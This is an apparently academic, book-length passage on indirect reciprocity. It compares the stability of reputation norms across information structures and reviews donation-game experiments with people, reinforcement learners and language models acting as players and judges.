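The most direct remedy is shared judgement, in which an institution judges each act and publishes the label. With 2% assessment errors, simple standing and stern judging are both stable again at any b/c above 1.04. The objection is that this assumes the problem is already solved, because somebody has to see the acts, keep the records and be trusted, and the payoffs omit the cost of doing so.

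Several competing institutions may be little better than none. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models groups whose members share opinions that differ from those of other groups, with b = 2, c = 1 and 2% errors. Simple standing resists defectors however many groups there are, but stern judging can fail when there are too many. It tolerates more groups if people interact mostly within their own. If groups mix freely, all watch the same acts and the only errors are 2% assessment errors, the b/c above which stern judging resists defectors can be calculated as 1.04 with one group, 1.6 with two, 2.1 with three and 5.8 with ten.

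**Gossip.** People can also reach agreement by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, modelled this in two forms, conversations between random peers and consultation of a single source. Each player first judges everyone by one randomly chosen act. In a conversation, one player then adopts another's opinion of a third. Gossip of duration τ multiplies the chance that two players disagree by e^(−τ). For stern judging, Murase and Hilbe give the minimum duration as

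τ* = ln[(2 − r/(r − 1/(2(1 − μ)))) × r/(r − 1/(1 − 2μ))], with r = b/c

The table converts this into conversations for μ = 2%. The third column is the number of times each of 100 players must hear about every other player between observations. The last column is the share of players who would have to adopt one common source's opinion to reach the same level of agreement.

| b/c | τ* | Times heard, group of 100 | Share using one source |
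|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 23 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 16 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 10 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.11 | 6 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3 | 23% |

The number of conversations needed grows in proportion to the group, because two players are certain to agree only once their opinions trace back to the same person. Peer gossip is therefore a plausible remedy for disagreement in a village but a poor one in a city, where a common source produces the same agreement with less effort. These figures also assume that talking doesn't reduce anyone's payoff and that people tell the truth and pass opinions on accurately, though defectors have good reason to lie. Even honest reports need a shared meaning. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation among language models dropped sharply when the models exchanged 0s and 1s without agreeing on what they meant.

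In *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024), observers judge a player by more than one act, without gossip or institutions. The magazine Lab Manager describes the rule as "look twice, forgive once", meaning that observers look at two acts and overlook one bad one.

Judging by two acts and forgiving one greatly increases agreement. Under stern judging with independent opinions and 2% errors, observers who judge by one act regard half of the players as good. If they judge by two and forgive one, they regard more than 99.9% as good, because a bad label requires two bad verdicts. Only about 4% of observers regard a defector as good, so the norm resists ALLD when b/c is above roughly 1.04.

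But forgiveness lets a player gain by cheating a little. A player who refuses a share r of recipients at random saves rc per turn as donor, and she gets a bad label only if both observed acts are refusals, which has probability r². Ignoring errors, she gains whenever rc > r²b, or r < c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing one recipient in six saves her 0.17 and loses her 0.08 in expected benefits. A simulation with only ALLC, ALLD and discriminators cannot reveal this weakness.

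Observers can give each player a score, rather than a good or bad label, and help anyone whose score is above a threshold. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that such scores correct errors, because one misperceived act lowers a well-regarded player's score without taking it below the threshold. Four of the leading eight norms then become robust to private and unreliable information.

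The same slack lets a player at the top of the scale alternate between refusing and helping without ever falling below the line, provided scores move one step up or down and the top lies at least one step above the line. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the required b/c rises when reputations respond weakly to new acts, or when help responds weakly to reputations. A scale fine enough to absorb errors may therefore need a higher benefit than a plain label would.

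Generosity has done less well in models with two labels, good and bad. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tested leading-eight players who sometimes give a good label to someone who should get a bad one, or sometimes help someone they consider bad. Generous labels mostly added noise and let defectors invade. Limited generous helping improved results in a few cases but never produced full cooperation.

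### The same payoffs under four information structures

Murase and Hilbe's conditions make it possible to hold the norm, the payoffs and the error rate fixed and change only who knows what. With 2% assessment errors, discriminating is the best way to act at these values of b/c:

| Information structure | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares one opinion | above 1.04 | above 1.04 |
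| Everyone sees every act and judges privately | 1.06 to 2.0 | never |
| One observer per act, then gossip with τ = 0.32 | 1.09 to 1.5 | above 2.0 |
| One observer per act, no gossip | never | never |

At b/c = 3, both rules work in the first row and neither works in the second. In the third row only stern judging works, and at b/c = 1.4 only simple standing does. A threshold quoted without its information structure could belong to any of these rows, so a study has to report the following alongside b and c:

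- the chance that a given player sees an act, and what happens to a label when nobody sees the act or the donor doesn't know it;
- the rate of each kind of error, and whether observers err together or independently;
- whether players exchange opinions, how often, and whether they can lie;
- the deviants against which the norm was tested, including players who ignore reputations and players who refuse only occasionally.

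Simulations can also measure agreement directly by recording, for each player, the share g of the others who consider her good. The average of g is the overall share of good opinions, and in a large population h_G is the average of g² divided by the average of g. When half of all opinions are good, h_G is 1 if everyone considers the same half of the players good, and 0.5 if each player is considered good by half of the others. In the second case, knowing that one player considers someone good doesn't help predict what others think of her.

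## Running the game with people

A simulated player helps only if its strategy requires it. People may also help because they like to, because someone has just helped them or because they feel watched. In the laboratory, experimenters have to measure help given for these reasons before they can attribute the rest to reputation.

### How a session runs

Typically, ten to sixteen students sit at computers separated by partitions, read the instructions and answer a few questions that check their understanding. They then play six to eighty rounds for real money.

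Experiments with people use small stakes. In the first, *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000), a donor paid 2 Swiss francs and the recipient got 4. *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2009) set c at 6 points and b at 15, with each point worth 0.1 francs, and gave everyone a starting balance of 100 points. That covers 16 acts of help, but a participant could expect 40 turns as donor, so someone who always helped and was never helped would have ended far below zero. *Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a replication of the first experiment, gave each player £4. Helping cost £0.50 and brought the recipient £2, so the £4 covered eight acts of help, but one player had nine turns as donor.

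Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, avoided the problem by paying donors c for refusing and nothing for helping. A donor who helps still gives up c, but no balance can fall. They set b at $1.25 and c at $0.25 or $0.75.

Experimenters have used three ways to assure participants that nobody can repay them:

- **No pair meets twice.** Bolton and colleagues promised this to groups of 16 people playing 14 rounds. The promise rules out strict alternation of roles. If everyone alternated, those who began as donors could only ever meet the eight who began as recipients, and 14 rounds would need 28 people. So they let some participants have the same role twice in a row.
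- **Roles never reverse.** Wedekind and Milinski told participants that direct reciprocity was impossible. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and six turns each as donor make 60 encounters. Some pairs must therefore have met again, and the promise could hold only if the same person was the donor both times.
- **Nobody knows whom she is facing.** Engelmann and Fischbacher drew pairs and roles at random for 80 rounds in groups of 16, so each pair met about five times without knowing it. Seinen and Schram (2006), in *Social status and group norms*, also re-paired the same people. According to Bolton and colleagues, they led participants to believe that the group was twice its real size, so the result depends on what participants believed about meeting again.

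In the replication, which drew roles at random, players had between two and nine turns as donor, and those with more turns earned less (a correlation of −0.72). Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, had both members of each pair decide as donors, which gave 11 decisions per person, compared with seven in the experiment by Bolton and colleagues. On arrival, each participant drew a sealed envelope containing the one round and role that would count for payment. Each decision therefore had only a 1 in 22 chance of counting, so helping, which cost €0.50 if the decision counted, cost about 2 cents on average. The average benefit falls in proportion, so b/c stays the same, but with so little money at stake other motives may weigh more.

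Studies also differ in what donors see. Wedekind and Milinski showed the whole group every past choice, under pseudonyms. Engelmann and Fischbacher showed only the donor how often the recipient had helped in his last five turns. In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), Milinski, Semmann and colleagues let everyone watch every choice for 16 rounds. The table lists what each design controls.

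| Experiment | Participants | What donors saw | Controls for | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedekind and Milinski | 79 | all the recipient's choices | repayment | help without reputations; whether donors reward others or build their own score |
| Milinski and colleagues | 138 and 23 planted refusers | all choices by everyone | a lack of bad recipients | help without reputations; limits of memory |
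| Bolton and colleagues | 192 | nothing, the last choice, or also the last choice of the person it affected | repeat meetings; help without reputations | passing help on; contagion; a known last round |
| Seinen and Schram | random pairs in large groups | nothing, or the last six choices | help without reputations | beliefs about repeat meetings; whether donors reward others or build their own score |
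| Engelmann and Fischbacher | 80 | the last five choices of half the players | rewarding others as against building a score | passing help on; contagion |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 168 | the last choice and that of the person it affected | repeat meetings; passing help on; a known last round | help without reputations |

### Donors respond to the recipient's record

In seven of Wedekind and Milinski's eight groups, the recipients who got money had better scores on average than those who did not. The replication found the same in six groups of ten. Recipients who got help scored 0.9 points above the average for their group and round, and those who were refused scored 0.5 below it. The effect is modest, and the replication's analysis of individual decisions found it only with adjusted scores and after leaving out everyone who always or never gave.

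Neither experiment had a condition without scores, and in both, donors who helped a well-regarded recipient also improved their own scores. The experiments show that donors pay attention to reputations, but not that reputation makes helping worthwhile. In the replication, players who gave more earned less, and players' final scores had no significant relation to their income.

Seinen and Schram included a condition without scores. They found that many donors considered the recipient's score and that a substantial share also considered their own. A donor who considers both may be giving to reward the recipient or to raise her own score so that others will help her later.

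Engelmann and Fischbacher separated these motives by hiding half of the scores. Each participant had a public score for 40 of the 80 rounds. During the other 40, later donors could not see how she had behaved, though she could still see the public scores of others. Everyone knew from the start that the two halves would switch. The rates of helping were as follows:

| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score hidden |
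|---|---|---|
| Donor's score public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score hidden | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when helping could benefit their reputation. Donors whose own scores were hidden still favoured recipients with better scores in all five sessions, so some people reward good behaviour at their own expense.

Engelmann and Fischbacher also report the average profit at each public score, from which the chance of receiving help can be calculated using b and c. It was 0% for players who had not helped in their last five turns as donor, and 16%, 30%, 43%, 64% and 66% for scores of 1 to 5. Each act of help stays on the record for five turns as donor, during which a player is a recipient about five times. Up to a score of 4, each additional act raised the chance of help by an average of 16 percentage points, so it was worth about 5 × 0.16 × 15 = 12 points, twice its cost. The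 fifth was worth only about 1 point. The most common public score was 4, while the most common hidden score was 0.

Twenty of the 80 participants never helped while their scores were hidden but helped several times while their scores were public. Twelve of these also showed no clear response to the recipient's score, which makes them the selfish donors Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted. Participants who at least doubled their helping when their scores were public and did not respond to recipients' scores earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who rewarded good recipients and cared little about their own scores earned 0.69 times the average. If people copied the most successful players, the players who make a good score valuable by rewarding it would disappear.

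A donation game can also affect cooperation in a different game played before it. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which 20 groups of six paid into a common pool under two names. People contributed much more under the name that carried over into rounds of the donation game. Scores alone may not sustain cooperation in groups. *Groups and scores* (Duca and Nax, 2018) tested several scoring rules in group games, and cooperation declined steadily under all of them.

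### How much help remains without reputation

How often people help when nobody can earn a reputation depends strongly on b/c. Bolton and colleagues found help in 19% of encounters at a b/c of 1.7 and in 75% at a b/c of 5, in the condition where donors saw nothing. Engelmann and Fischbacher found help in 32% of encounters at a b/c of 2.5 when both scores were hidden.

Donors who care about the recipient would produce this pattern, since to help him they must value his money at c/b or more of their own, and c/b falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 across these three cases. But donors also help because someone has helped them. In Bolton and colleagues' experiment, donors who saw nothing about the recipient helped 39% of the time at the higher cost if they had been helped on their last turn as recipient, and 12% if not. At the lower cost, the figures were 81% and 73%.

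A study with a b/c of 5 starts from a baseline of about three quarters, which leaves little room to detect an effect of reputation.

### Does helping rise with b/c as predicted?

People help more when b/c is higher. When Bolton and colleagues also showed donors how the recipient's last partner had behaved, people helped in 46% of encounters at the higher cost and 86% at the lower. Gaudeul and colleagues compared b/c ratios of 2.5 and 5 and found helping rates of 68% and 78%.

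However, lowering the cost increased helping by 56 percentage points when donors saw no information about reputations, compared with 40 when they saw the most. Giving donors the most information instead of none increased helping by 27 points at the higher cost and 11 at the lower.

A closer test is whether a good label was worth more than it cost. Where the record covers only the last choice, Δv is about b times the extra chance of help that a good label brings. Helping pays if that extra chance exceeds c/b, and the published rates allow the comparison:

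| Experiment | c/b | Extra chance of help after helping | Did helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and colleagues, last choice shown | 0.2 | 0.11 | no |
| Bolton and colleagues, last choice shown | 0.6 | 0.13 | no |
| Bolton and colleagues, past partner also shown | 0.2 | 0.33 | yes |
| Bolton and colleagues, past partner also shown | 0.6 | 0.29 | no |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.49 | yes |
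| Gaudeul and colleagues | 0.4 | 0.33 to 0.39 | almost |

People helped most often in the two conditions where helping paid, but help did not collapse in the others. At a c/b of 0.6, people helped in 46% of encounters even though a good label returned less than half of its cost. The third row may be too favourable, because it is based on only about twenty decisions about recipients who had refused, and Bolton and colleagues found that people who gave more earned less in all their treatments.

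These results do not locate the threshold q > c/b. Bolton and colleagues used the threshold to predict that donors should help when they see the recipient's last choice (q = 1) and not when they see nothing (q = 0). At the lower cost, three quarters of donors helped at q = 0, and showing the last choice did not increase helping. At the higher cost, showing it increased helping in both sessions. The results support the idea that reputation affects helping when the cost is high, but comparing only q = 0 and q = 1 cannot show where between them the change occurs.

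A direct test would hold b and c fixed and show donors the recipient's record with a known probability q, such as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The simple rule q > c/b would be a poor guide to the result, because not everyone discriminates. In the last round of Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, about 48% of participants discriminated at least partly. With that share, a b/c of 5 and an average of ten rounds, the formula for Δv under image scoring gives a break-even q of about 0.5, far above the 0.2 given by c/b.

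### Do people ask whom the recipient refused?

To test whether people use image scoring or standing, Milinski and colleagues secretly instructed one member of each group to refuse everybody. People using either rule should refuse this player, but doing so damages their reputation only under image scoring. Across 23 groups, others refused the people who had done so almost as often as image scoring predicts, and far more often than standing predicts. Those who had refused the planted player also refused others less, as if to repair their scores.

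Half of the groups received extra information about past partners, which had no obvious effect, probably because everyone had already watched every choice. Milinski suggests that standing is too demanding for people, because missing one observation can leave them unable to judge a refusal, whereas a score of +15 is still useful if they miss a few.

Limited memory cannot be the whole explanation, because some experiments showed participants the information on screen. The table gives the rate of helping by the recipient's last action. The rates for Gaudeul and colleagues come from the last round, in which participants stated what they would do in each case.

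| The recipient last | Bolton, c/b = 0.2 | Bolton, c/b = 0.6 | Gaudeul, c/b = 0.2 | Gaudeul, c/b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helped a helper | 91% | 66% | 92% | 77% |
| helped a refuser | 80% | 49% | 82% | 77% |
| refused a refuser | 75% | 32% | 42% | 38% |
| refused a helper | 50% | 29% | 43% | 44% |

If donors followed simple standing, only the bottom row would be low, while under stern judging the second row would be low too. Gaudeul and colleagues' results look like image scoring, since their participants treated the two kinds of refuser nearly alike. Bolton and colleagues found a gap of 25 points at the lower cost, but it was not statistically significant and was based on fewer than twenty decisions.

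Individual plans vary more than these averages. Of Gaudeul and colleagues' 168 participants, 48 planned to help everybody, 46 to help only those who had helped, and 18 to help nobody. Another 16 planned to refuse only recipients who had refused a helper, the plan closest to standing, while 19 planned to refuse only those who had refused a refuser. In all, 77% chose one of the four plans predicted by Gaudeul and colleagues' evolutionary model, which they take as support for it. But those four are all the plans that always help helpers, and two of them ignore how the recipient's past partners had behaved.

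Other experiments do find that people excuse some refusals. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) report that participants generally helped people who had refused to help selfish partners, but not those who had refused helpful ones. Many participants looked only at the recipient's own behaviour, but a substantial fraction consistently considered how the recipient's past partner had behaved too.

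Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation*, let 152 students choose up to four pieces of information before deciding whether to give up 100 points so that the recipient got 300. In a quarter of decisions they looked only at the recipient's own choices, and in 14% they looked at nothing. When they checked the recipient's choices first, his past partner's record affected their decision only if he had refused to help. This may reconcile some of the other findings, because averages over all recipients hide an effect limited to refusers. However, both the recipients and the donors who decided whether to help the students were computer programs. Most of these donors counted only how often a student had helped, so a student gained nothing from refusing the right people.

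Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked for judgements instead of decisions. In one of their three scenarios, Alice asks her colleague Bob to take over her night shift, and he agrees or refuses. Some descriptions made Alice a willing colleague and others a shirker. The third scenario described a donation game. Each scenario had 200 participants, who rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9:

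| | Night shift | Personal advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

These are median ratings. People approved of helping a bad recipient, which counts against stern judging. The median rating for refusing to help one was exactly the midpoint, and the ratings clustered there, so participants were not split between approval and disapproval. But participants only rated donors, with no money at stake, and might treat the same donors differently in a paid game.

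The neutral rating's implications for the theory depend on how people arrive at it. If they ignore the refusal, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good, as all of the leading eight require. If they move her to a middling reputation, refusing lowers her standing and donors have some reason to help freeloaders. The scenarios did not specify the donor's earlier reputation, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities. The survey in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, which collected 1,850 responses in November 2024, can. It varied whether the donor and recipient were each good, bad or neutral beforehand and whether the donor helped or refused, which gives 18 conditions with about 100 responses each. Comparing the ratings of good, neutral and bad donors who refuse the same bad recipient shows whether the donors keep their earlier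 reputations or all move towards the middle.

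## Running the game with learning programs and language models

People come to the laboratory with habits of helping. A reinforcement learner, a program that tries actions and repeats those that earned high payoffs, starts without habits, so any help it gives has to come from the payoffs and the labels. Experiments with these learners can therefore show whether selfish agents discover indirect reciprocity. Language models are trained on human writing, including papers about this game, so experiments with them show whether models that may have learned about indirect reciprocity in training apply it.

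### Why learners fail from scratch

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues had learning agents play the donation game with public labels. The agents had to learn both how to label donors and how to treat recipients with each label. According to a summary by Lin and colleagues, cooperation did not arise from scratch.

The agents may learn to refuse because a good reputation has no value at the start. Untrained agents act at random, so a player labelled good gets no more help than one labelled bad, and the value of a good reputation, Δv, is 0. Helping therefore costs c and brings no return. Once the agents have learned to refuse, nobody gives the help that would make a good label valuable.

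Anastassacos and colleagues found two solutions. One was to add a minority of agents with a fixed strategy. If these agents help only those labelled good, a good label brings some benefit from the start. By the break-even formula for image scoring, with all labels known and w = 0.9, they would need to make up 12% of the population at b/c = 10 but 61% at b/c = 2, so a small minority is enough only when b/c is high.

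The other way out was a bonus for strategies that do well against a copy of themselves. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the formula:

reward = α × own payoff + (1 − α) × S

S is what the agent would earn if its partner used the same strategy. For an agent that always helps, S = b − c if S counts one turn in each role. Helping lowers the agent's real payoff by αc and adds a bonus of (1 − α)(b − c). The agent therefore gains by helping if (1 − α)b > c, even if no one ever responds to its label. This is Hamilton's rule with 1 − α in place of relatedness. With b = 5 and c = 1, the agent gains by helping at any α below 0.8.

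Help that appears under such a bonus is therefore weak evidence for indirect reciprocity. A researcher who uses one should also run it with shuffled labels, which carry no information. Lin and colleagues raise a similar objection to LR2, a method by Ren and colleagues that adds the agent's own reputation to its reward, because it builds in what the experiment should demonstrate, that a good reputation benefits the agent.

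Learning is easier when the researcher fixes the assessment rule. Under image scoring, the learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* move from refusing everyone to discriminating. Under each of the leading eight rules, the matching strategy persists if γ > c/b and donors nearly always know the recipient's label. But a strategy is easier to maintain than to discover, and *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* tests the two separately. It first places agents in a population with an existing norm, then lets them develop a norm and cooperation together.

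### Tracing a reward back to the act that earned it

Even when other players already reward a good reputation, a learner may not find out. Suppose a donor can give any amount between 0 and 1, at b = 10 and c = 1. Each opponent gives an amount equal to the recipient's score, recipients report truthfully what they received, and a score is the average of the last five reports. If the learner now gives 0.1 more:

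1. It loses 0.1 at once.
2. The recipient's report about it rises by 0.1.
3. Its score rises by 0.02.
4. Each later donor gives it 0.02 more, which is worth 0.2.

A single later turn as recipient brings in twice what the extra gift cost. But the learner receives only its total payoffs, which swing by as much as 10 from one encounter to the next depending on whom it meets. Standard methods try many actions and pick out those that tended to precede high payoffs. They easily detect the immediate cost, but the small, delayed benefit is lost in the noise. The effects also continue past step 4, because the later donors' gifts change those donors' own scores. Lin and colleagues call this the influence attribution problem.

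Their solution, the reciprocity gradient, replaces trial and error with a calculation. The learner watches the other players and fits a small model of how each one gives and rates. It then replays past pairings in a simulation built from these models. Because gifts and ratings vary continuously, it can multiply the effects along every chain like the one above to find how a slight change in its own rules would change its total payoff.

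If everyone always helps at b = 10 and c = 1, a player earns (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 per interaction. The learner can't earn this much in the main experiment because one of its two opponents never gives. The other gives more when its own reputation and the recipient's are higher. Lin and colleagues use (10 − 1)/4 = 2.25 as the reference, which the learner earns if it helps only the cooperative opponent and always gets help from it. To reach this, the learner has to work out whom to help and how to rate the others.

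| Three players, b = 10, c = 1 | Payoff per interaction | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity gradient | 2.23 | 99% |
| Three standard methods | 1.54 to 1.81 | 69 to 80% |
| Reciprocity gradient, each ordered pair meets once | 1.81 | 80% |
| Three standard methods, each ordered pair meets once | 1.38 to 1.55 | 62 to 69% |
| Always helping both opponents, at best (calculated) | 2.00 | 89% |

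With every standard method, the agents ended up giving the same amount whatever the recipient's reputation. That amount was close to zero according to the paper's main text but full help according to its appendix, and the payoffs are consistent with either.

The last row shows why the share of the reference is a poor measure of whether an agent discriminates. At b/c = 10, a learner that helps everybody can come within 11% of the reference. At c = 5, it would earn nothing, while a learner that helps only the cooperator would earn 1.25. Lin and colleagues raised c to 5 in one of their simpler tests to distinguish the two kinds of learner. They also examined the rules the agents had learned, which is the better check. In all 20 runs of the main experiment, the learner gave little to players with a low reputation and much to those with a high one.

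The 99% figure depends partly on players meeting repeatedly. When each ordered pair met only once, an episode had six encounters. The learner still discriminated between recipients in six of seven runs, but in all seven it gave everyone the same rating. Lin and colleagues explain that giving someone a good rating benefits the learner only if the improved reputation changes how that player later treats the learner, and a single round-robin leaves almost no time for this.

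The opponents in these experiments never changed their rules, so the results show that a learner can find a good response to a given population, but not that the population would keep helping if everyone learned. Such a learner could still help test whether a norm is stable, by placing it among players who all follow the norm and checking whether it learns the norm's action rule. Lin and colleagues came close to this test with opponents who judged sternly. In a group of three, the learner discriminated in all five runs when it knew the opponents' true rules and in seven of ten when it had to estimate them.

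In groups of 5 to 30, it earned 93 to 95% of 4.5 by helping everybody. Nearly all recipients were good, so it would have gained almost nothing by discriminating. The same weakness lets unconditional helpers spread in evolutionary models, and a table of payoffs alone would not have shown it.

### Language models as players

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran the game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each run used 12 copies of one model. Each agent started with 10 units and, as donor, could give away any part of what it held. The recipient got twice that amount, so b/c was 2. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that agent had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

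After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Average holdings rose reliably over the generations only for Claude. In each model's best run, the average donation grew by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and shrank by 1.65% for GPT-4o. One tenth-generation Claude agent's strategy opened with a donation of 62% and had detailed rules for stingy recipients, while a GPT-4o agent's strategy opened with 6%.

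Final holdings, the study's main measure, exaggerate such differences because gifts compound. If everyone gives 40% of their holdings in every round, the average after 12 rounds is about 172 units. At 50% it is about 394, at 60% about 931, and at 100% it is 30,720. The donation rates are therefore a better guide to how much the models differ in generosity.

Two of the five Claude runs failed. Donors in these runs gave an average of 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups starting below some threshold end in mutual refusal. Theory predicts something similar, since defection is always stable and discriminators need a minimum share to spread. But three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%.

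When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. With longer records, the agents may have used second-order information to excuse those who had given little to stingy recipients. Vallinder and Hughes point out that donors also learn more from longer records about how generous the population is in general, which may be all the agents needed.

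In one version of the game, donors could also spend x units to take 2x from the recipient. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and grew much poorer. Claude agents did better with the option than without it, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Either the threat of punishment was enough to improve their results, or the improvement was partly luck.

Zhu and colleagues object that donors in this design relied on a central record of what others had done, and that the fixed number of rounds makes refusing the only equilibrium. The second objection is only partly right, because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be and so could not reason backwards from the last one. Zhu and colleagues also hid the end of the game in their own main condition.

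Their experiment replaces the central record with gossip. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. The recipient then chooses one of five tones (praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words, which every agent can read from then on. The prompt tells agents to maximise their own long-run payoff with a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows how often donors helped when they believed the game would continue indefinitely, with standard errors over five runs.

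| Model | Zhu and colleagues' category | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | chat | 36% (± 8) | 99% (± 1) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | chat | 0% | 94% (± 2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0% | 94% (± 3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 8% (± 3) | 60% (± 22) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0% | 98% (± 2) |
| Kimi-K2 | reasoning | 0% | 73% (± 16) |
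| Qwen3-235B | reasoning | 0% | 69% (± 24) |

Every model helped more with gossip. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models tend to help even when it doesn't benefit them. Some chat models fit this pattern in the known-endpoint condition, but two of the four chat models never helped without gossip, just like the reasoning models. Five runs are too few to tell which of the three models with large standard errors cooperates most.

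After an agent refused to donate, reasoning models mostly wrote critical gossip, while chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. Replacing these messages with a bare 0 or 1 lowered cooperation in several models, even when the agents had agreed on what the digits meant.

Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if γ ≥ c/b, but the strategy in their proof has the same flaw as image scoring. Under this strategy, donors refuse anyone ever reported for refusing, and recipients report truthfully. If a donor with a clean record refuses a known refuser, he reports her and no one helps her again. She does better by helping him, so the strategy is not an equilibrium.

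A recipient gains nothing by reporting truthfully, even if readers of the log excuse refusals to help people with a bad record, as under simple standing. Honest gossip in this game therefore depends on recipients having no reason to lie.

It therefore matters whether the agents really excuse such refusals, but one of the robustness tests can't show this. Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never wrote messages. The others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. But because it was silent, nobody could get a bad report for refusing it.

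A harder test added two agents that always refused to donate, praised each other and falsely accused the others. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the two liars, apparently by checking the gossip against their own experience.

### Language models as judges

Models can also act as the observer. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to call a donor good or bad after the donor had helped or refused someone. Their 43,200 prompts varied the names, the setting and the recipient's reputation. From the answers, they calculated how often each model approved of helping and of refusing recipients with good and bad reputations.

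All models except Llama 2 7B, the smallest of an early family from Meta, generally judged helping a good recipient as good and refusing one as bad. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, as people did in the survey by Yamamoto and colleagues. The models disagreed more about refusing bad recipients, with judgments ranging from mostly bad, as under image scoring, to mostly good, as under simple standing. Newer and larger models were usually closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B followed stern judging, under which refusing a bad recipient is good and helping one is bad.

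The stability test from the chapter on assessment rules shows how much this range matters. Suppose a judge always approves of helping a bad recipient and approves of refusing one with probability p. Helping then raises the donor's chance of a good label by 1 − p, and a good label is worth b. Donors have a reason to refuse only if (1 − p)b < c, or

p > 1 − c/b

The judge has to excuse at least four in five refusals when b/c = 5, but only half when b/c = 2. A model whose judgments fall between the two rules can therefore support discriminators when b/c is low and undermine them when it is high.

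Pires and colleagues put the norms into an evolutionary simulation with 100 players, b/c = 5 and error rates of 1%. Players could always help, never help or help only the good. With public reputations, the average rate of cooperation was as follows:

| Norm that everyone judges by | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

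Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing, so their norms would produce cooperation of about 50 to 75%. GPT-4o did worse than expected for a model so close to simple standing, because it sometimes approved of refusing to help a good recipient.

With private reputations, the norm of Llama 3.3 70B went from producing the most cooperation to producing almost none, as the theory of stern judging predicts. The norm of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, gave moderate cooperation whether reputations were public or private. Which kind of reputation applies depends on how people use the models. A single model that publishes one verdict creates a public reputation, while people who each consult their own model may get conflicting verdicts about the same person.

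Instructions changed the models' judgements, sometimes in ways that would lower cooperation. Pires and colleagues told some models that their judgements could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All of these models moved towards image scoring, which, with public reputations, would lower cooperation for a model that had started near simple standing. Asking models what would happen if everyone judged as they did had no consistent effect, and it led Llama 3.1 8B to call donors bad in every situation.

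### Faults to look for

Experiments with language models are cheap (Vallinder and Hughes paid between $0.09 and $10.21 per run), so researchers can check for several faults that would be expensive to rule out in experiments with people.

Language models may recognise the game. The prompts of Zhu and colleagues call it a donation game and label the choices "cooperate" and "defect", which are standard terms in the literature. Vallinder and Hughes described the rules without naming the game and asked how many units the donor would give up, but they warn that one model may have seen more about a particular game in training than another. A simple check is to run the game again as a story, such as one about travellers who host each other, with the same payoff structure but unusual numbers and no technical words. If the rate of helping changes much, the first result was partly a response to the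 label.

The rest of the wording matters too. In Pires and colleagues' study, nearly all the models' judgments varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and the setting had an even larger effect. Zhu and colleagues prompt agents to consider whether deviating at this step would raise their total payoff, which is how game theorists test for an equilibrium. That hint may partly explain why the agents agreed with equilibrium predictions. A study should report results for several phrasings, including one that does not tell agents to be selfish.

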